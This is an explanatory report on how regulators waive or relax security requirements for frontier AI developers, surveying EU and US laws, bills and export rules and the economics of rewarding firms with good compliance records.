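# Waiving security requirements for trusted AI developers, and the risk of regulatory capture

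## What does it mean to waive a security requirement for a trusted AI developer?

A regulator waives a security requirement when it exempts a particular company from a protection, or a check on that protection, that the law would otherwise require. Here the companies are frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Checks take up these firms' time and money, and a regulator with few inspectors may prefer to send those inspectors to firms with worse records. But a regulator that stops checking a firm may not notice when the firm no longer deserves its trust, and it may have stopped checking because the firm wanted it to.

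Definitions of frontier AI differ. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) include developers whose systems match or exceed the most advanced current models and would pose elevated risks if stolen or misused. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, but they concede that this definition is too imprecise to write into law. A regulator still has to define the term, because a developer outside the definition has no security requirement to meet and needs no waiver.

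### What the requirements protect

A security requirement is a binding duty to protect models, their weights and the systems around them against theft, misuse or escape from a test environment. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that encode what it has learned to do. They are expensive to produce, but a thief can misuse them cheaply and without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

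The developer's internal systems around the weights include its networks, passwords, source code and research records. An attacker could use some of these to reach the weights, and some are worth stealing for themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) covers the research methods behind a model. Nobody can lock these methods away as a single file because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

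A test environment is a closed-off computer system where a developer tests what a model can do, including tasks such as hacking that would be harmful outside it. Its security has to keep the model in, rather than keep intruders out.

For the weights, RAND proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers whom a system at that level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, meaning hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random.
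- SL2: most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have not singled out the target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

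Each level includes every measure from the levels below it, and the burden rises steeply. RAND's model system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Outside reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3 the developer also needs continuous penetration testing (commissioned attempts to break in) and an elite outside team with access to its designs and code. RAND offered these measures for calibration and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A firm that falls short of SL3 therefore breaks no rule unless a law or contract makes SL3 binding.

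RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since proposed a first set of requirements for that level, but publishing requirements does not show that anyone can meet them. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. An official considering waiving a measure at SL4 or SL5 therefore has no expert consensus on that measure's value.

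The levels also cover only the theft or copying of weights. A developer could reach SL4 and still run a leaky test environment or leave paying customers free to misuse the model through ordinary access.

### The rule, the check and the response

Oversight is a regulator's work of setting requirements, verifying that firms meet them and enforcing them. Mitch and colleagues, who compared US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, treat these as three separate elements. A regulator can relax any one of them without changing the others.

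If the regulator relaxes the requirement, the developer may lawfully operate with different or weaker protection, such as one independent security layer around its weights where the rule demands two. This does not always harm the public. The payment-card industry's security standard, for example, lets a firm depart from a rule as written if it can show that its alternative achieves the same objective. Such an alternative is equivalent protection, meaning a safeguard that provides at least as much security as the one the regulator waived.

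Verification covers the audits, inspections, tests and reports that show whether a firm meets a requirement. A regulator that relaxes verification keeps the requirement but checks compliance less often or less closely. The lightest form is self-attestation, in which the firm states that it complies and the regulator accepts the statement without an outside check.

A regulator relaxes its response when it knows of a breach and lets it pass, or acts less severely than it could. Some of this leniency is ordinary practice. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the regimes they studied used penalties sparingly, kept them for serious, repeated or wilful failures, and otherwise gave firms a chance to correct the fault. The lack of a fine is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, though it is stronger evidence if the fault is still there a year later.

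Cutting verification can also weaken the rules that remain, because a regulator cannot respond to a breach that nobody has found. Even strict rules and heavy fines can have little effect on a firm that no one inspects.

### Waivers and their neighbours

A discretionary waiver is an official's case-by-case decision not to apply a requirement or a check to a party it would otherwise cover. An exemption is a rule that leaves a whole class of parties or products outside a requirement from the start. American usage varies. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorized the agency to grant one and "exemption" when that authority is implied. That distinction matters to a court, but where the worry is misplaced trust, it matters more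 whether an official picked out one firm or a legislature described a class.

A regime that Mitch and colleagues sketched for the United States illustrates the differences. A new institute in the Commerce Department would set security standards for developers whose models exceed thresholds of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). It would check compliance through inspections, quarterly risk reports and independent government penetration tests. The thresholds act as an exemption, because a developer below them has no obligations under the regime, regardless of whether it is trusted. The institute's director would grant a waiver by excusing one named developer above the thresholds from this year's penetration test.

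A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. For example, Congress might exempt a developer from fines if spies stole its model weights even though it had followed a recognised security standard. The developer must still meet the standard to be protected, and it can know in advance what the standard requires.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product or method for a limited time under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. (This differs from a programmer's sandbox, which is a closed-off test environment.) For example, the institute might let a developer test a new way of isolating weights in one data centre for six months, with government engineers present. Unlike a waived inspection, a sandbox normally brings the regulator into closer contact with the firm.

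Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to act on a breach, or not to look for one, while the rule stays in force. For example, the institute would be exercising enforcement discretion if it took no action when a developer failed to submit a quarterly risk report. ACUS distinguishes this from waivers and exemptions by timing, since an agency grants those in advance but declines to enforce after the violation has happened.

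Any of these arrangements can carry a sunset, a date on which the waiver or law ends unless someone renews it. A sunset puts the burden on the firm to make its case again, rather than on whoever wants the old rule back.

### What makes a developer trusted

A developer has trusted status when its record or reputation earns it lighter treatment. This status can be formal, conferred by a certificate or a place on a list, or informal, as when an inspector habitually doesn't visit.

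The best basis for treating a developer as trusted is a verified record, meaning that outsiders have examined the firm repeatedly and found it in order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies partly on such records. It collects performance indicators from plant operators and directs inspections towards those with recurring or serious events. A record is reliable only if the checks behind it are. Mitch and colleagues cite an evaluation of the scanning tools used to vet payment-card firms, which found that some tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities and that firms with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates as a result.

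Reputation is weaker evidence. A developer that publishes a detailed security policy, employs respected specialists and speaks candidly about risk may be more likely to have good security, but none of this shows that it meets a given requirement today. Several leading developers have published security frameworks, but these are not legally binding and differ in their thresholds and promised controls.

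Officials can also come to trust a developer because they are close to it, through former colleagues, government contracts or political support. That closeness may be informative, because an official who has worked alongside a security team for years knows things that no audit would record. But it also gives the firm a way to obtain leniency for reasons unrelated to its security.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business scholar David Moss define regulatory capture as what happens when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation, or its application, away from the public interest and towards the industry's. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler Review, quotes their definition. Because the public interest is hard to define, Carpenter has proposed in ProMarket that one way to identify it is by the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts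 have upheld.

### A developer with three clean years

Suppose a law requires a frontier developer to protect its weights to SL3 and to pass an independent penetration test every year, before it releases its next major model. In each of the last three years, the testers found no route to the weights, and the developer knows of no theft. It now has a new model ready and asks the regulator to let it skip this year's test, which would take several weeks.

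The developer's record is evidence of how secure its earlier systems were, but the tests behind it didn't examine the new model, which is probably a more attractive target. The absence of known thefts is even weaker evidence. RAND notes that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so an intrusion could have gone undetected during three years without a known theft.

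The regulator could answer in three ways.

| | Waives the test | Accepts self-attestation | Does not follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect the weights | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Duty to take the test | Lapses for this release | Gives way to a signed statement | Stands, and the developer breaks it |
| What the regulator learns about this year's systems | Nothing, unless it sets conditions | What the developer looked for and chose to report | Nothing |
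| The developer's legal risk | None for the missing test | Possible liability for a false statement | A later official may still act |
| What outsiders can see | A decision, if the regulator publishes it | A statement, if the regulator publishes it | Usually nothing |

A waiver at least requires someone to make a decision. The regulator can ask for reasons, limit the waiver to a single release, and demand equivalent protection, such as a test by a government team on a shorter schedule. The public loses very little if the substitute is as thorough as the original requirement. Without a substitute, the developer still has a duty to protect the model weights, but no outsider knows whether it is meeting that duty.

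Where the law requires an independent test, accepting a developer's self-attestation instead waives the independence requirement, even though the developer still has to vouch for its own security. The official therefore needs the power to grant that waiver. Other industries' experience with self-attestation is discouraging. In the early years of HIPAA, the US law that protects health records, the health department relied mainly on firms' own assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, as Mitch and colleagues recount. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits of a sample in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known vulnerabilities. It now requires outside assessments of many contractors.

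Neither case shows what a frontier developer would do. Unlike the leading AI firms, many health-care providers are small and have little security expertise, and Mitch and colleagues say that public data were too thin for firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security. I think one limited but important lesson still applies: a firm can vouch for its security in good faith and be wrong because no one independent has tested it.

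If the regulator does not follow up, the developer releases its model in breach of the law and hears nothing. The developer has no assurance, because a new official could reopen the matter. The regulator has set no conditions and given no reasons that anyone could challenge. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the regulator held back because it trusted the developer. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose substantially, and a regulator in that position will leave many breaches alone whether or not it trusts the firms.

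## Which laws let officials relax requirements for AI developers?

Regulators can decline to act on a violation without any special power, but they usually need a law that allows them to tell a developer in advance that a requirement will not apply. By the end of 2026, the European Union and the United States had a handful of laws, policies and bills of this kind. Most have little to do with the security of model weights. The European Commission's promise about enforcement to companies that signed a voluntary code comes closest to rewarding frontier developers for being trustworthy.

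### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. These systems must meet requirements including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Before selling one, the provider (the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this check itself.

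Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in its country, allow a specific high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete. The applicant has to justify the request with exceptional reasons. activeMind.legal's *Article 46* lists these as public security, the life and health of persons, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. For example, if a storm knocked out part of a country's power grid, the authority could allow a new control system before its assessment was finished. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission afterwards.

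A developer's good record is not one of the grounds for permission under Article 46. The article suspends the assessment but not the requirements, and the authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets them. An official in a hurry therefore has to reach that conclusion with less evidence than the assessment would provide.

The authority has to tell the Commission and the other member states about the permission. If another member state objects within 15 days, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. The article does not require the authority to publish its reasons, and it gives competitors and the public no formal say.

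Article 46 barely affects frontier developers, because it covers AI systems, meaning products built for use, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A developer might still want a derogation if it built a high-risk product on its own model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most such products but left those for critical infrastructure with national authorities. It is unclear whether the AI Office could grant a derogation. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, gives the office the same role as a market surveillance authority. But the binding text gives it the powers in the Act's section on market surveillance, and Article 46 is in a different chapter.

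Nobody needs to settle that question soon, because Article 46 has almost nothing to suspend until the high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act also contains a better model for relaxing requirements. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements for products where they overlap with other EU product laws that already protect health, safety or fundamental rights to an equivalent level. It must specify the products, requirements and conditions, and either the Parliament or the Council can block the measure within three months. The exemption applies to a class of products and depends on equivalent protection, not on a company's reputation. It does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

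### Arguing a model out of the strictest rules

The Act imposes security duties on frontier developers through its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

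These duties have no equivalent of Article 46, but a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk and should be exempt from them. It can make this argument when it notifies the European Commission that the model meets or will meet the threshold, which it must do within two weeks of finding out. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end as soon as the provider is told, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the rules. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

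This is legally a decision about how to classify a model, but it is very close to a discretionary waiver because an official examines one company's case and lifts a security requirement. However, the test is what the model can do, so a careful developer and a careless one should get the same answer if their models are equally capable.

A company releasing one of the world's most capable models would struggle to make the argument. It is more useful for models that used a lot of compute but have since fallen behind. The number of such models will grow as the frontier advances, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it must do when technological changes make this necessary. Even after accepting the argument, the Commission can later designate the model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

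### What signing the Code of Practice brings

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It sets out how a provider can show that it complies with the Act, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and the Code adds no legal obligations, but the Commission treats signatories differently from other companies.

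The first difference was temporary. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the following year, the European Commission promised that if signatories had not yet implemented everything in the Code, it would assume good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Its example of measures that might take time was the cybersecurity measures in the safety and security chapter, so it was announcing in advance that it would tolerate security gaps at the most advanced AI companies, provided they had signed.

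This was enforcement discretion that expired on 2 August 2026, and the Commission gave up less than it might appear. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office's enforcement powers over these providers began only on that date, so until then the office could not have fined companies that refused to sign either. Signatories probably benefited in practice from the office's close cooperation, which was meant to let them release models without delay. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls supervision in that period "very cooperative". His firm represents AI providers before the regulator, so he saw it first-hand, though from the industry's side.

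Other differences have no end date. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they "benefit from increased trust" because they are open about their measures. Companies that do not sign have to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's item by item. They may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, summarises the Commission's guidelines as saying that adherence to the Code may be a mitigating factor when fines are set. This leaves the size of any reduction open, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

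This is trusted status in the earlier sense, and the Commission nearly calls it that. Its reasoning is partly sound, because the regulator has fewer questions to ask a company that has described its safeguards in a standard format. But a company becomes a signatory when a senior executive fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. It can sign or withdraw at any time, and if it opts out of a chapter, it loses the benefit for that chapter. The signature is evidence of what the company intends to do, and nobody has to inspect its security before the lighter treatment begins.

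The Commission publishes the names of signatories that agree to be named, so outsiders can see who has the status. They cannot see how that status affects a given case, because when the office asks a company fewer questions, it makes no formal decision that anyone could appeal and publishes no reasons. Outsiders can still send in information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on others' models.

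So far, signing the Code has not stopped the regulator from questioning companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked about safety and security, including how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. That second set fits the Commission's stated approach, since those companies had given it the least information. But by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code in 2025, for more details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in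 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Whether the lighter treatment is harmful depends on how much checking remains. Uuk also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use and test results. If they are right, requests for information and access are among the few outside checks on providers, and a promise to send signatories fewer requests reduces that checking as well as paperwork.

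### Settlements and sandboxes in the EU

The Omnibus gives the AI Office two further ways to be more lenient with a developer. Both apply only to products that the office supervises. These are most of the products that a developer builds on its own model, and any that form part or all of a very large online platform or search engine. If the office is investigating such a product, the company can offer commitments to fix the problem. The office may make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. A company that breaks a binding commitment can also be fined.

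This is a softer response to a suspected breach, but outsiders can follow it because the office must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision. If a national authority has referred a case and the office decides not to act, the office must give that authority its reasons within four months but need not publish them.

The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox for the same products, with priority for smaller firms. The company and the office agree a plan for a limited period before the product goes on sale. The EU's sandbox is also a safe harbour, because a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, though it still has to pay for damage it causes.

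### The SANDBOX Act in the United States

An American bill with a similar name, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), would go much further. The bill, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on 10 September 2025, would let AI developers and deployers apply to have federal regulations waived or modified while they test a product or offer it to consumers temporarily. They would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says that office would coordinate the agencies, which would evaluate requests concerning their own rules.

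A draft bill described in Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) offered temporary relief from a rule's "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements." This is closer to a discretionary waiver than a safe harbor, because officials would decide each application and the rule would stop applying to a company they approved. Some reporters still call it a "safe harbor," including Mitchell (2025) in *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI ‘sandbox’ bill creating safe harbor*.

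Under the draft, officials would review whether the software threatened health and safety, among other harms, but would not require the company to have a clean record. IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* says the company would agree to reduce risks to consumers and safety in exchange for the waiver. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten in total. The programme would end 12 years after it began, and some decisions would have deadlines as short as 90 days, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. The two-year term would be a real limit if officials reassessed the waiver at each renewal. If they renewed it by habit, it could last through several generations of frontier models, and officials could learn very little about the last generation from evidence about the first.

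Lawfare points out that the bill covers practically every federal agency regulation, including those that Congress ordered an agency to write. It does not let officials waive federal statutes or override state laws, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

Whether officials could waive a frontier security duty would therefore depend largely on how Congress drafted it. If a statute itself required developers to protect their weights, the science office could not waive that requirement. If Congress instead told an agency to set the standard, as in the regime that Mitch and colleagues sketched, a developer could apply for a waiver. The bill would have little effect on current federal policy towards frontier models, since neither the June 2026 executive order nor the voluntary White House Accord of that September is an agency regulation.

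The SANDBOX Act is not law. As of May 2026, LegisLetter's record listed the bill's last action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, and AGORA's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Cruz, a Republican, would have to reintroduce it in a Senate his party no longer controls, since Uuk's newsletter notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections.

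### Agency waivers under memo M-25-21

The US government already has a waiver procedure for AI, but it applies to the government's own use. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These practices include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* explains that a system is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for certain important decisions or actions. One example is an AI system that decides who receives a benefit. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21*, updated in May 2026, still treats the memo as the framework for federal agencies.

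Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a specific use. The officer must first assess the risks of that use and find in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede the agency's critical operations. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time.

The weakness is that agencies grant their own waivers. According to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025), the memo also tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers, so the official who judges a waiver works for an organisation under pressure to grant it. The main safeguard is disclosure. Agencies must track waivers and report them to OMB, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and publish them with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement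 by Federal Agencies*. However, the memo gives outsiders no formal chance to object before a waiver takes effect.

This power affects a frontier developer only as a supplier. If an agency waived testing for a benefits system built on a commercial model, the model would go into use with less scrutiny, but the developer's duties concerning its weights, networks and test environments would not change. The memo also doesn't cover national security systems, where a compromised model might do the most damage.

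### California's certificates

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, is a different kind of law, one that gives developers some advantage for passing a private body's examination. In the version State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by its AI.

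That defence would have made the bill a safe harbour. It would have made certified developers harder to sue successfully after an accident, without lifting any security requirement or stopping any inspection. If thieves stole a certified developer's model and used it to damage a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue, but it would have a harder case to win. The risk of being sued is one of the outside pressures on a company to maintain its security, so a defence of this kind weakens that pressure in return for whatever the certifier checks.

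A certificate's value under the signed act depends on how much of that defence the legislature kept. Without the defence, a certificate would mainly help a company's reputation, though officials and customers might still treat it as a reason to ask fewer questions.

### Validated end users: fewer licences, more security duties

In export control, by contrast, the US government relaxes licensing requirements in return for extra security duties. An American company normally needs a licence to sell certain advanced technology abroad. Under its validated end user programme, the Commerce Department can approve a foreign customer in advance, and suppliers can then ship it specified goods without a separate licence each time. In October 2024 the department opened the programme to data centres that want advanced AI chips.

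A data centre had to disclose its physical and digital security and its customers' identities, accept visits from US officials, and report regularly on how it used the chips. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, reviews each applicant's record. The committee must agree unanimously to approve an applicant, but can remove one by majority vote. The Commerce Department publishes the names of approved customers and the goods they may receive.

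The department no longer examines each shipment, but it can inspect the site where the chips end up. This trade makes sense only if officials actually visit and withdraw approval when they need to. The department showed that it can withdraw approval in August 2025, when it revoked the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China. The programme applies to frontier developers only where they run or rent data centres abroad, and it relaxes export licensing but does not relax the protection of their models.

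### Which of them waive a requirement?

Article 46, M-25-21 and the Commission's decision that a model poses no systemic risk all remove a requirement or a check in an individual case, as the SANDBOX Act would. The treatment of Code signatories and the AI Office's settlements only soften enforcement. SB 813, as first proposed, would have changed liability. Validated end user status replaces one form of control with another.

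| Power | Who decides | Main test | How long | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | National authority; Commission if a state objects | Exceptional public need | Until the assessment is complete | A check on high-risk systems |
| Systemic-risk decision | Commission | What the model can do | No set end; Commission can designate the model later | Extra duties on the model, including security |
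| Code of Practice | AI Office | Signing and keeping to the Code | First-year tolerance ended August 2026; the rest continues | Intensity of enforcement, possibly the size of fines |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | White House science office with agencies | Risks of the product and how the firm will reduce them | Two years, renewable up to ten | Almost any federal regulation |
| M-25-21 | An agency's own AI chief | More risk overall, or a serious obstacle to operations | Revocable at any time | Safeguards on the agency's AI use |
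| SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Private certifier approved by the state | Certification | While certified | Some exposure to lawsuits |
| Validated end user | Committee of federal departments | Record, security and openness to inspection | Until withdrawn | Individual export licences |

These laws would do little for the developer that wanted to skip its penetration test after three clean years. Only the systemic-risk decision could free it from a duty to secure its model, and its record would be irrelevant to that decision. If it had signed the Code, it could expect fewer questions from the AI Office, but that would have been true from the day it signed, before it had any record.

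## Why might a regulator ask less of a developer with a good record?

The most obvious reason to ask less of a developer with a good record is that it frees scarce inspectors for firms with worse ones. It also reduces the money and time the developer spends complying with rules, which go out of date quickly in a fast-moving industry. The prospect of lighter treatment gives firms an incentive to build a good record, and firms tell more to officials who do not treat them as suspects.

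### Scarce inspectors and ageing rules

Agencies rarely have the staff to enforce everything. *Nonenforcement and the Dangers of Leveraging*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that a general prohibition can fit a particular situation badly, so letting officials decline to enforce it often makes sense. Court cases also take up staff time. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as saying that opponents contested four out of five of his decisions in court.

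In frontier AI, regulators are mainly short of skilled people. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a dearth of technical expertise in government but count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A regulator could visit ten firms every year, but it would struggle to find people who can attack a developer's network as a skilled intruder would. Sending those people to a sound firm leaves them less time to test weak ones.

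One of the models that Heyes surveys supports fewer, deeper inspections. Frequent visits give a firm a reason to invest in hiding its faults, for example by setting up clean areas to show inspectors, whereas thorough visits encourage it to make its operations easier to inspect. A regulator might therefore test a developer's defences only every second year if each test went much deeper. But this argument applies to developers regardless of their record.

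Much the same is true of outdated rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A fixed threshold can also waste regulators' attention on models that have fallen behind, as the EU's may.

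If an official can waive an obsolete test, the regulator and the developer both avoid pointless work. But the test is equally pointless for all developers, whatever their record, so it is better to change the rule for everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a change of this kind, in which whether the rules apply would depend on facts about the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, instead of the properties of one model.

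### Persuasion with penalties behind it

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of when a regulator should be lenient with a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that some firms obey the rules because they think they should, some obey only when it benefits them, and many do both at different times. A regulator that punishes every fault antagonises firms that meant well, while one that relies only on persuasion lets calculating firms exploit it.

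In a pyramid of responses, the regulator starts by explaining the fault and asking the firm to fix it. If the firm does not, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm cooperates. Suppose inspectors find that too many of a developer's employees can copy its model weights. They would first agree a date with the developer for cutting off the surplus access. If the developer missed the date, it would get a formal warning, then a fine, and eventually perhaps a ban on releasing its next model.

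Persuasion works as a first step because the firm knows the regulator can impose tougher measures if it doesn't cooperate. That threat is missing if the regulator can only ask, and nobody may believe it if the only penalty available is to shut the company down.

A good record gives the regulator a reason to start at the base of the enforcement pyramid. But the pyramid governs how officials respond to a fault they know about, so it is not a reason to stop looking for faults.

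Research on pollution control supports using both persuasion and penalties. *Enforcement of continuous compliance with air quality regulations*, a thesis, describes compliance as a bargain in which the agency withholds penalties while a plant tries in good faith to comply. Shimshack and Ward (2005), who studied water pollution, found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds on average in the following year, including the fine's effect on other plants through the regulator's reputation. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. Warnings may therefore achieve little where nobody has seen the regulator issue a fine.

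A developer knows far more about its own systems than any inspector does, so candour may be the most valuable thing a regulator gets in return for restraint. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged. A firm that reports this must plug the machine back in. If the regulator fines the failure too heavily, no firm reports it and more machines stay unplugged. Similarly, a developer that finds an intruder in its network will hesitate to tell a regulator that fines every intrusion.

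The usual solution is to penalise a failure lightly if the firm reports it and much more heavily if the firm hides it. In another model that Heyes summarises, a regulator that requires self-reporting can audit firms less often but has to punish them more often. Candour is therefore a good reason for leniency after a disclosure and a reason for somewhat fewer audits. Some audits are still necessary, because the larger penalty deters hiding only if somebody might discover what the firm hid.

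### Harrington's two groups

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington gave a more exact defence of rewarding good records. He wanted to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though fines were rare and small. Connecticut regulators knew of 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, at an average of $221, according to figures from his paper that Heyes repeats. A firm that compared only this year's expected fine with this year's compliance cost would have broken the rules.

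In Harrington's model, firms also consider how the regulator will treat them in future. The regulator divides firms into two groups, here called trusted and distrusted. It rarely inspects trusted firms and treats their violations mildly. It inspects distrusted firms often and fines violators as much as the law allows. A trusted firm caught in a violation moves to the distrusted group, and a distrusted firm that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back. Each firm knows these rules and chooses the behaviour that costs it least over time.

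In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) derives two thresholds for a firm's yearly compliance cost. Let p1 and p2 be the yearly chances of inspection in the trusted and distrusted groups, F1 and F2 the corresponding fines, and u the chance that a distrusted firm regains trust after passing an inspection. The discount factor β measures how much next year's costs matter compared with this year's.

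- Lower threshold: p1F1, the expected fine in the trusted group.
- Upper threshold: p2F2 + βup2(p2F2 − p1F1) / (1 − β(1 − p1)).

A firm always complies if its compliance costs are below the lower threshold and never complies if they are above the upper one. If its costs fall between the two, it violates while trusted and complies while distrusted. The upper threshold is higher than the expected fine in the distrusted group because a distrusted firm that complies avoids the fine and also gains a chance of returning to lenient treatment. Economists call this extra incentive enforcement leverage.

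### A worked illustration

In this hypothetical example, compliance costs a firm 10 a year. The fine is 20, the legal maximum, for both trusted and distrusted firms. The discount factor is 0.95. Inspectors visit distrusted firms every year, and a trusted firm has a 10 percent chance of a visit each year. A distrusted firm that complies has a 20 percent chance each year of regaining trust.

The thresholds are then 2 and about 43.6, and the firm's cost of 10 lies between them. Adding up the firm's discounted costs over all future years confirms what it will do.

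| The firm's behaviour | Total cost if it starts trusted | Total cost if it starts distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 200 | 200 |
| Violates while trusted, complies while distrusted | 85 | 109 |
| Always violates | 276 | 400 |

The firm does best by breaking the rules while it is trusted. On average it does so for ten years before inspectors catch it, then complies for five years before it regains trust, so it complies a third of the time. At any moment two thirds of such firms are trusted and face a 10 percent chance of inspection, while the other third are distrusted and are always inspected, so the average inspection rate is 40 percent. If the regulator inspected all firms at that rate, the expected fine would be 8, less than the cost of complying, and no firm would comply.

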